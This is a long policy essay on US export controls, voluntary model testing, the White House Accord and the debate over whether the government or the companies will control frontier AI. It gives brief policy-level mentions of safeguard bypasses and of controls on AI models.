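A week before Biden left office, BIS published the AI diffusion rule, its most ambitious export rule. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with easier terms for close allies. It also covered the weights of the most capable closed models, meaning models whose developers had not made the weights available for download. According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, the Commerce Department named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance among the dangers it wanted to prevent.

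This rule was the first US export control written for trained models. Chip controls limit who can build or run a frontier model, but they don't stop someone from copying a finished model to a server abroad. The rule did not cover open-weight models.

The industry objected at once. Jason Oxman, who runs a trade group for technology companies, complained that the rule was rushed and would fragment supply chains and discourage the use of American technology. Nvidia's Ned Finkle said the rule would control hardware already found in gaming computers and do nothing for security. Both spoke for companies that stood to lose sales, but Oxman's complaint about the lack of consultation was reasonable for such a broad rule.

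In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (The Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). BIS took another 18 months to rescind it formally. The rescission also removed the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's guide to the replacement. The US government therefore has detailed rules about where the chips may go but no export control written for the models that run on them.

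### The export rules in force now

Trump loosened the chip rules before he tightened them. Until 15 January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning applicants should expect a refusal. It then switched to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips.

BIS defines these chips partly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H200, like the H100, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, below the limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review.

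The Bureau of Industry and Security attached a long list of conditions to the chip sales to China. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity needed to fill them. It may ship to China no more than half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely.

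BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. Under the written rules, a Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

A Chinese developer could also rent a foreign company's chips and use them over the internet, because the earlier rules mostly controlled where the physical chips went. BIS dealt with this in a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another restricted country. A group of linked data centres counts as one, so splitting the work between sites does not avoid the limit.

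The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that twelve million TPP is about 750 H100 chips. That is less than a hundredth of the cluster that an American company would have had to report under Biden's order. The comparison is slightly unfair, since one rule concerned domestic reporting and the other concerns supplying a rival, but it suggests how differently Washington treats American companies and a rival.

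Suppliers cannot avoid the rule by not asking who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't provide information about them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule can also apply to chips that are already installed, because a data centre that later starts renting them to a restricted customer needs permission. Operators that already have such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and videos to users.

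BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, had written the rule. This is a fairly literal form of securitisation, because security officials helped to write a rule that a trade office issued.

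The new rule has a similar worldwide reach to the diffusion rule, but a much narrower trigger. Most foreign data centres without restricted customers need no new licence, and the rule does not cover model weights. The title of the Legal 500's article, which suggests that the new rule is the diffusion rule under another name, therefore overstates the similarity. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

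### Voluntary testing and the June 2026 order

As it expanded the export rules, the government also asked American developers to cooperate. The AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that let its staff test new models before and after release. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on security and competitiveness.

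In these arrangements, a company gives CAISI access to a model, and government specialists test it for dangerous abilities and share their findings with the company. CAISI cannot order a delay or a change. Google, Microsoft and xAI later joined the scheme, but the Commerce Department soon took down the web page announcing this, according to The Cairo Review, which attributes the removal to arguments within the government and the lack of a clear legal framework.

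Meanwhile, Trump was trying to limit AI regulation by individual states. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws (Mondaq, *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*).

The administration then at least partly changed its mind because of a model called Mythos. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding exploitable flaws in software. Officials began drafting an order on government access to such models before release. An early draft would have made this access compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft gave the government up to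 90 days with each model, while companies wanted 14. According to press accounts relayed in Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026), the White House abruptly shelved the order in late May after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the president to warn that it would slow American companies down.

Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The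 order bars the use of these provisions to create compulsory licensing of new models.

In the text, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", which is earlier than the public release many news reports described. Anthropic had given Mythos to a small group of organisations first. Under the framework, the government would get such a model before those organisations and help choose them. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the order contains no criteria for that choice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that officials could use it against companies that had fallen out with the administration. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained instead that the government still could not block a dangerous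 release.

This may be less voluntary in practice. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access whether or not the law requires it. That seems plausible, because the government also buys the companies' models and licenses exports of the chips they use, and it temporarily restricted access to one Anthropic model, Fable 5, without any settled procedure for doing so. A company might reasonably decide that 30 days' access was a small concession for staying on good terms with the government.

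### The White House Accord and its deadlines

By September the administration had moved back towards leaving safety to the companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each of them should have four layers of control:

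1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor.

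The second, third and fourth layers depend on the first, which each company designs for itself. The government does not appoint the auditor, and the Accord contains no common method of testing, as Business Standard points out. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls were working as intended even if they were designed to do very little. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), another law firm's analysis, warns that such meetings between competitors could raise antitrust problems.

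Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and described the approach as self-policing. The Accord creates no legal duty, though it states that turning the measures into law may make sense over time. Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from many of the same companies in July and September 2023, just before he made some reporting compulsory. Microsoft and Amazon signed those commitments but not the Accord. Three years later, federal policy was close to what it had been in the summer of 2023, although models were far more capable.

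On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its vice-chairmen include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. It has 120 days to report, until 1 February 2027. According to press accounts summarised in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the questions in its charter include whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. If the task force recommends such a law, Trump's officials will be proposing a narrower version of the reporting that he abolished in 2025. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

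Members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed the first deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance. The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline. The auditors will start work up to a month before the standards are due.

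For now, the states impose more of the binding rules than the federal government does. Crowell & Moring mention state laws that require safety plans and reports of serious incidents, including an Illinois law that requires safety audits. They also describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that includes many of the Accord's principles. If it passed, companies would be legally required to do some of what they have so far only promised.

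### How long each technology took

A rough numerical comparison with the internet needs a starting date for each technology. For the internet, the usual choice is the first ARPANET connection, in October 1969. Frontier AI has no obvious starting date, but June 2020 is a reasonable choice because that was when OpenAI began offering outside customers access to GPT-3, the large language model that preceded the ones behind ChatGPT.

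| | Internet, from October 1969 | Frontier AI, from June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First security restriction designed for the technology | About 14 years, when the military began to separate its sites from ARPANET | 2.3 years, with the chip rule of October 2022 |
| First operation by companies on their own account | Almost 22 years, counting from the start of the Commercial Internet Exchange in July 1991 | 0 years |
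| End of the government's own service | 25.5 years, with the closure of the NSFNET backbone in April 1995 | Not applicable; the government never ran one |

The phrase "on their own account" excludes the private contractors that ran ARPANET's equipment from the beginning, because they did so for ARPA. PSI and UUNET were selling commercial connections a little before the exchange opened, so counting from then would shorten the 22 years slightly.

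The 2.3-year figure depends on the starting date. Counting from June 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives 5.3 years. Counting from ChatGPT gives a negative number, because the chip rule came first. All of these are well short of 14 years. But if AI began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave the field its name, the first restriction came 66 years later, and public money paid for the work during much of that time.

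A more awkward problem with counting the chip rule is that it restricted hardware. The United States and its allies were already restricting exports of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc in 1969, so on the same basis the internet's interval would be zero. The best reason for treating the two differently is that officials wrote the 2022 rule partly with powerful AI in mind, whereas nobody wrote the Cold War computer controls to hold back ARPANET. A stricter test would count only restrictions on the models themselves. The first was the diffusion rule, which came 4.6 years after GPT-3 went on sale and which the government never enforced.

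## The view that the government will take control

American AI companies can still refuse most of what Washington asks of them. People who expect a government takeover know this, but they base their prediction on what the models will be able to do within a few years. They argue that once AI can decide a war, no government will leave it in private hands, whatever its officials now think about free markets.

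### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known version of this argument is in *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. He called the effort The Project and insisted that he was forecasting it, though he also thought it was the least bad option.

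He began by estimating that the computing power behind the best models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were making that power about three times as useful each year, for a combined annual gain of roughly tenfold. Extending this trend, he projected AGI by about 2027. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies as AI researchers. He thought these would make a decade of progress in a year or less and produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by 2030.

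Aschenbrenner also thought that no private company could stop a determined Chinese intelligence service from stealing its model weights. That would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guarded data centres, which he believed companies could manage only with the government's help. He considered security almost a sufficient reason for The Project by itself, and he expected the discovery of Chinese spying to help trigger it.

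He also expected superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so he put AGI in "a category more like nukes than the internet". He thought a chief executive who controlled such a system might be able to overthrow the government. Americans already expect elected governments to command the armed forces, so he thought leaving this weapon with a company would be the radical choice. He was unimpressed by the companies' own safeguards, since OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman, its chief executive, in November 2023 and taken him back within days.

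Aschenbrenner imagined the leading companies merging "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) into a joint venture with the government. The venture would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, and he did not necessarily expect the government to own anything. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. After the most dangerous period, companies would sell civilian versions, as Boeing used what it had learned from bombers to build the 707 airliner. This would be an extreme form of soft nationalization, in which private owners no longer made the important decisions.

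He cited two precedents in reply to those who thought Washington too slow for this. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, and the full bomb programme began only in December 1941. In early 2020 officials dismissed Covid, then shut down the country within weeks. These precedents make the forecast hard to test before its deadline, because a government about to take sudden action looks the same as one that will never act.

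### How the dates have held up

| What Aschenbrenner forecast | His date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025 or 2026 | Happened. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, had passed 94% by May 2026; human experts score about 70% |
| A frightening demonstration, perhaps of hacking | Before The Project | Arguably happened, with Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 |
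| Washington asks whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AI | 2026 or 2027 | Began early. A commission set up by Congress recommended one in November 2024 |
| The leading companies merge and Congress provides trillions | By 2027 or 2028 | No sign of either |
| The main researchers move to a secure site | Between late 2026 and 2028 | No sign of it |
| Superintelligence | 2030 | Not yet due |

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts against events up to May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and electricity had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones had not. In November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, which it likened to the Manhattan Project, but the programme put the government's own laboratories to work on AI for science and did not take over the AI companies. Although Aschenbrenner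 had asked whether anyone would have run the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, the administration that same month approved the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to an Emirati company and a Saudi one.

Dubach also cites looser export controls as evidence against the forecast. That was fair in May, but the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is evidence for the forecast.

The evidence on theft fits Aschenbrenner's view less well. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November 2026 elections, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing model weights. Many people in Washington have heard such warnings, but the government has not taken control. Public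 proof of a major theft might still change that. But Wiblin suggests a law requiring companies to fix their security before they train stronger models, which would leave the companies in charge of the work.

### Many levers instead of one project

Other forecasters accept that national security will draw the government in but doubt that it will set up a single project. Investors have put more than a trillion dollars into the industry. Google and Meta have built their AI laboratories into the rest of their businesses, so the state could not easily separate the two. American officials also tend to credit competition for the country's lead, and they could get most of what they want with much less trouble than a takeover.

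Officials have plenty of precedents to draw on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Defence contractors' staff need security clearances. In 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives. On this view, officials would combine such measures to suit each problem. If a rival state started hiring away top researchers for enormous sums, for example, the government might restrict researchers' travel, station its own staff in the laboratories and pay for joint research, without buying shares in the companies.

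The Cairo Review groups the government's means of control into three stages. In the first, visibility, the government learns what companies are building through reports, tests and disclosure of computing clusters. In the second, conditional permission, it gains a say in some releases, who may use the riskiest abilities, and whether a company may publish a model's weights. In the third, operational integration, companies develop some models in secret for the armed forces and spy agencies, come to depend on that work, and get chips and electricity ahead of others. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures disappoint the government or a crisis occurs.

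The essay names four triggers that could push Washington to the third stage or beyond:

- **A capability threshold.** A model can find unknown software flaws, make biological engineering much easier or carry out long research projects alone, especially if its maker admits that a general release would be unsafe.
- **Loss of visibility.** Officials find out too late about a major training run or release, or cannot assess it for themselves.
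- **Military dependence.** The armed forces rely on frontier models for cyber operations, targeting or warning of attack, and demand guaranteed access and the power to override the company.
- **A geopolitical shock.** China makes a breakthrough, for instance, or a rival combines frontier models with its military in a way that threatens the American advantage.

So far the stages have not come in order. Compulsory reporting, part of the first stage, existed under Biden and then disappeared. The temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 belongs to the second stage. According to press reports, Amazon's cloud business had told officials about a possible way around the model's safeguards, which Anthropic considered a limited problem. Meanwhile, in an example of the third stage, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic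 engineers working inside the agency. The stages are therefore more useful as a list of the kinds of government control than as a timetable.

The triggers have not readily led to government control either. The Cairo Review describes Mythos as an early case of the first trigger, but Washington responded with a voluntary scheme. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" of superintelligence, but according to the essay, this is contingency planning and the country is not close to formal nationalization.

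People who expect a harder takeover reply that a frightened enough government would find ways around the legal and financial obstacles. They may be right, in which case the disagreement is mainly about how frightened officials will become. The forecast of gradual control can't be proved wrong if every contract and safety test counts as soft nationalization. A fairer test is whether the government can stop a release that the company wants to make, and the Fable 5 restriction is the closest case so far.

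### Why Washington could let the internet go

Aschenbrenner's contrast between nuclear weapons and the internet suggests why the two histories differ. The US government could hand the internet's backbone to companies because nobody thought that running it would win a war. The Pentagon had already moved its own sites to a separate network, so it kept the part it needed. It could not divide frontier AI as easily, because the same model can both find flaws in an enemy's systems and write a company's invoices. If officials come to see such a model as decisive, they will want to control all of it.

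The most vivid version of this argument is *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* by Torenberg (2026), who works at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Torenberg imagines that a private company invented the atomic bomb in 1945. The company offers President Truman two bombs, each with a switch that disarms it near a city, and keeps unrestricted ones for itself. Few people would expect Truman to accept. Torenberg was criticizing Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. But the imaginary company is the only supplier, whereas the Pentagon can choose among several AI companies, so it has less need to seize control of one.

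The history of other technologies gives the inference mixed support. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer points out that every revolution in communications brings calls for state control, or even ownership. The American government acted on such calls in 1918, during the First World War, when it took over the telephone and telegraph companies. It gave them back a year later. Encryption fits Aschenbrenner's view less well. The government classed strong commercial encryption as a munition until 1996, then gave up most of its export controls in 2000, partly because the software was already available abroad. Officials still thought that codes mattered in war, but a government that wants to keep control of a technology must also be able to.

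### What industry leaders expect

Some of the people who run AI companies talk about nationalization as a real possibility. In March 2026, Futurism reported a warning from Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military. He said Silicon Valley would bring about the nationalization of its technology if it expected to take everyone's white-collar jobs and also refuse to help the armed forces. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, replied "Good point". Karp's prediction was conditional, and it was also convenient for him, because companies could avoid that outcome by helping the military, as Palantir already does.

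Altman said at about the same time that it had long seemed to him "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but he added that this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". Futurism presents his comments as a sign that he expects nationalization in the long run, which his words don't quite support. Together, the remarks show that industry leaders take the possibility seriously, but they give little reason to think it probable.

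### People who want public ownership

Unlike Aschenbrenner, other writers argue that the public should own the AI companies. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett made a moderate version of this case in May 2026. They compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control because it can power a city or destroy one. They worry that a few firms will turn economic power into political power. They also think the public has earned a share of the profits, because it paid for decades of research and produced the data that models learn from. The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* sets out their argument and then disagrees with it.

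Ackerman goes further and would pay the owners nothing. He calls the question one of sovereignty and wants the government to act through the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules. Part of his evidence is a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as a claim that smaller disasters are acceptable. That reading is harsh, because a threshold for blocking a product does not excuse the harms below it. Anthropic's support for the bill is better evidence that a leading AI company already accepts some government power over releases.

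Bruce Schneier had earlier called for a publicly funded model. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, which he wrote with Sanders, proposes that the government take over the two companies if they fail commercially, which neither has done. The government would then run their research as national laboratories and their data centres as public utilities, like water or electricity. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. Ackerman wants nationalization because AI is so dangerous, whereas Schneier and Sanders regard superhuman AI as fanciful and think the business may not be profitable.

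Public ownership of infrastructure has an American precedent. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, recalls that in 1921 Henry Ford bid for a government dam and factories in Alabama. Congress turned him down, and the site later became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The government had built that dam itself, but in 1939 the authority bought a private company's power system for about $78 million.

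### Objections to a takeover

Compensation is the most obvious obstacle to outright government ownership, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Schneier and Sanders mention talk of trillion-dollar valuations for both OpenAI and Anthropic. At that price, the two would cost about ten times the $200 billion research budget that Congress oversees. The companies would be much cheaper if the government waited for them to fail. Ackerman proposes taking them without paying, which would end up in court. Aschenbrenner largely avoids the problem because his version of government control does not need a change of owner.

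A harder objection to answer is that the most valuable parts of an AI company cannot be seized. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former frontier-lab engineer who writes as jhallard, argues that much of the work depends on judgement nobody has written down, and that a few researchers can make the difference between a leading model and an ordinary one. Many of these researchers are already rich, and California law lets them move freely to a competitor. Meta hired some of the best with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and had still not caught up by early 2026.

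jhallard imagines what would happen if the government forced a company to remove a model's refusals. The staff comply, but take twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers resign, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors become nervous, and the company can no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government rescues it in exchange for board seats, and ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind. This is a thought experiment, and it depends on the staff and customers having somewhere else to go. If the government merged all the leading companies at once, as Aschenbrenner expects, they would have far fewer choices.

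Schneier and Sanders would pay civil-service salaries and let anyone who objected leave. That might be enough to keep a useful public service running, but a government that wanted the best models in the world would have to worry more about losing staff.

Critics also expect research to slow down under state control. In Conversations with Tyler's *Christopher Kirchhoff on Military Innovation and the Future of War* (2024), Kirchhoff, who helped to create the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, called the national laboratories "a place where good science goes to die". He contrasted the iPhone, whose processor changes every year, with the F-35 fighter, whose design the Pentagon froze in 2001 and which became operational only in 2016. He would rather have the intelligence agencies help private companies protect themselves, as they eventually did with cybersecurity firms. The Manhattan Project is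 a counterexample, since it produced a bomb in under four years. Lockheed Martin, a private contractor, built the F-35, so the delays are better evidence of problems with military purchasing than with public ownership. They still weaken Aschenbrenner's proposal, because he offered Lockheed as a model for The Project.

The researchers' bargaining power may not last, as jhallard concedes, because every leading laboratory is trying to automate its research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable people can resist pressure because those people can quit. One with 15 executives in charge of mostly automated research would look more like an ordinary defence contractor, which the government knows how to manage. The government might get what it wants by waiting, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience". Aschenbrenner expected AI to automate AI research at about the time The Project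 began. If he was right, a takeover would become easier at about the time the government began to want one.

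## The view that the companies will keep control

The main reason to expect companies to stay in charge is that the US government depends on them for frontier AI. Running a technology takes money, computers and skilled staff, and the government has little of what frontier AI needs because it never built it. For now, the people who know how to build frontier models work for companies, and the government has no comparable laboratory. If it seized a company, it would lose many of the staff. The companies can therefore refuse terms they dislike.

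### Money, computers and staff

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns xAI, together expect to make up to $828 billion in capital investments in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Much of this will pay for data centres and chips. The White House asked Congress for just over $2.8 billion for AI research for the 2026 fiscal year (National Science and Technology Council, 2026, *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement*). The companies' investment could be nearly 300 times that amount.

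The true gap is probably smaller. Agencies tend to spend more than the president requests, and the council's estimate for 2025 is about $4.2 billion, which would make the ratio about 200 to one. The company figure also includes Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, while the federal figure leaves out what agencies spend on using AI and has no line for the National Security Agency. But even if only half the companies' spending is for AI and the real federal total is five times the 2025 estimate, the companies would still be spending about 20 times as much.

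The gap is also growing. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The federal request for 2026 was about a third below the 2025 estimate. The council says that federal research "intentionally complements industry investments", so the government isn't trying to match them.

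It could afford to spend far more. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts American defence spending this fiscal year at roughly $1 trillion. The Pentagon has asked for $4.2 billion in fiscal 2027 to build its own AI infrastructure, a programme new to its budget, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. At the hardware prices the research group Epoch AI lists for two large company systems, $4.2 billion would buy roughly 80,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, a generation newer than the H100. xAI plans to install 550,000 chips of about the same generation in its second Memphis data centre. The Pentagon's system would be substantial, but about a sixth of that size.

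In 2019 companies owned 40% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and government and university laboratories ran many of the leading machines. By 2025 the companies' share was 80%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the change to faster corporate growth: the leading company systems became 2.7 times as powerful each year, while the leading public ones became 1.9 times as powerful. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count of chips, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures are worldwide, so the US government's share is smaller than the public total.

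The government may find it harder to get staff than chips. The general federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, a tiny fraction of what Meta has paid to recruit leading researchers. NIST, the government's standards agency, plans to raise the budget of CAISI, its model-testing centre, from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. If each employee cost $250,000 in salary and overheads, and CAISI spent nothing on computers, $28 million would pay for about 110 people.

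Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, partly blame the government's habit of hiring contractors for technical work, which they argue has drained agencies of expertise. They want the government to employ its own AI specialists and build its own data centres. In-house experts could also judge what companies were selling. Klee Dienes, the engineer who credited the internet's success to its public origins, gave Haddad an example of what can happen without such experts. When he flew medical helicopters in Iraq in 2009, the Army issued his unit a program for setting up its radios. It opened to a blank screen and a menu of 17 numbered actions. He later concluded that the contract had listed 17 items and the lowest bidder had delivered exactly those.

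### What NSF had that the government now lacks

In the early 1990s NSF was paying for the internet backbone it later gave up, and could have kept the backbone running by renewing a contract. The government today has no frontier laboratory that it could keep that way.

Still, NSF depended on companies too, as the ANS affair showed. The companies knew more about running networks, but NSF could set conditions because they wanted its money and contracts. The AI companies' expertise therefore doesn't settle who will be in control on its own, because control also depends on how much they need from the state.

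### How Anthropic's founders keep their votes

Companies can also protect their decisions from their own investors. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. It divides its stock into five classes, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes:

| Class | Who it is for | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share; 49.9% of all votes on general matters |
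| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Other employees | Votes on limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No general vote, except where the law requires one |

Holders of Class A shares have 49.9% of the votes, so even if they all backed a resolution that Anthropic should release its models faster, the founders' one share would defeat it. The founders decide by majority how to vote that share, so any four of them can overrule every other investor, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Public investors also cannot choose a director on their own, because the trust picks four and the founders' share decides the election of the other three.

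The trust is meant to keep Anthropic from pursuing only profit. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says the trust should have five independent trustees, with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. They cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but they can replace the majority of the board that oversees him. Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once their special share is gone, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies used to adopt this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers, because an outsider has to win at least two annual elections to replace most of the board.

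The same structure would limit what the government could do with a stake. If it bought half of the Class A shares on the stock market, it would have just under 25% of the votes on general matters and could not elect a director without the founders' support. It would need a law or a special agreement to get more control. The golden share in US Steel is such an agreement, and the Trump administration has already used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, as the R Street Institute notes.

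On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The share structure can help the company resist pressure from shareholders, but it gives no protection from a court order or an act of Congress. Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, spent years resisting shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

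Formal votes may not be enough to withstand business pressure either. The OpenAI directors who briefly removed Sam Altman had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, an arrangement he had helped design. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, other investors and the staff, who held valuable shares, pressed the board until it gave way. Two of the directors who had fired him then resigned. Anthropic's general counsel told worried clients at the time that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic.

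However, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, although revenue was growing by 47% a quarter. Only about $70 billion falls due within a year, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale. The founders could probably afford an unpopular decision next year, but a long delay in releasing new models would be much harder to afford.

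### Companies and the rules they live under

AI companies also help write the rules that apply to them. Under the White House Accord, each company designs its own safety controls. Amodei has gone further and proposed binding law. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he argued that even "an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the danger (reported in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

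Amodei set out the legislation in a second part in November. Frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test them and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government would be able to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

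David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had fought the order on early government access to models, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that an agency responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to treat the interests of existing companies as the public's. President Carter later put him in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. Kahn found the board so thoroughly captured that he helped to abolish it.

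Parts of Amodei's plan could favour large companies. Anthropic can afford resident evaluators and lengthy risk assessments more easily than a startup can, and a slowdown benefits whichever company is ahead. But the waiting period would fall mainly on companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and the government would gain the power to block Anthropic's training. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. They had little reason to protect Anthropic's lead, though they might all benefit from keeping newcomers out.

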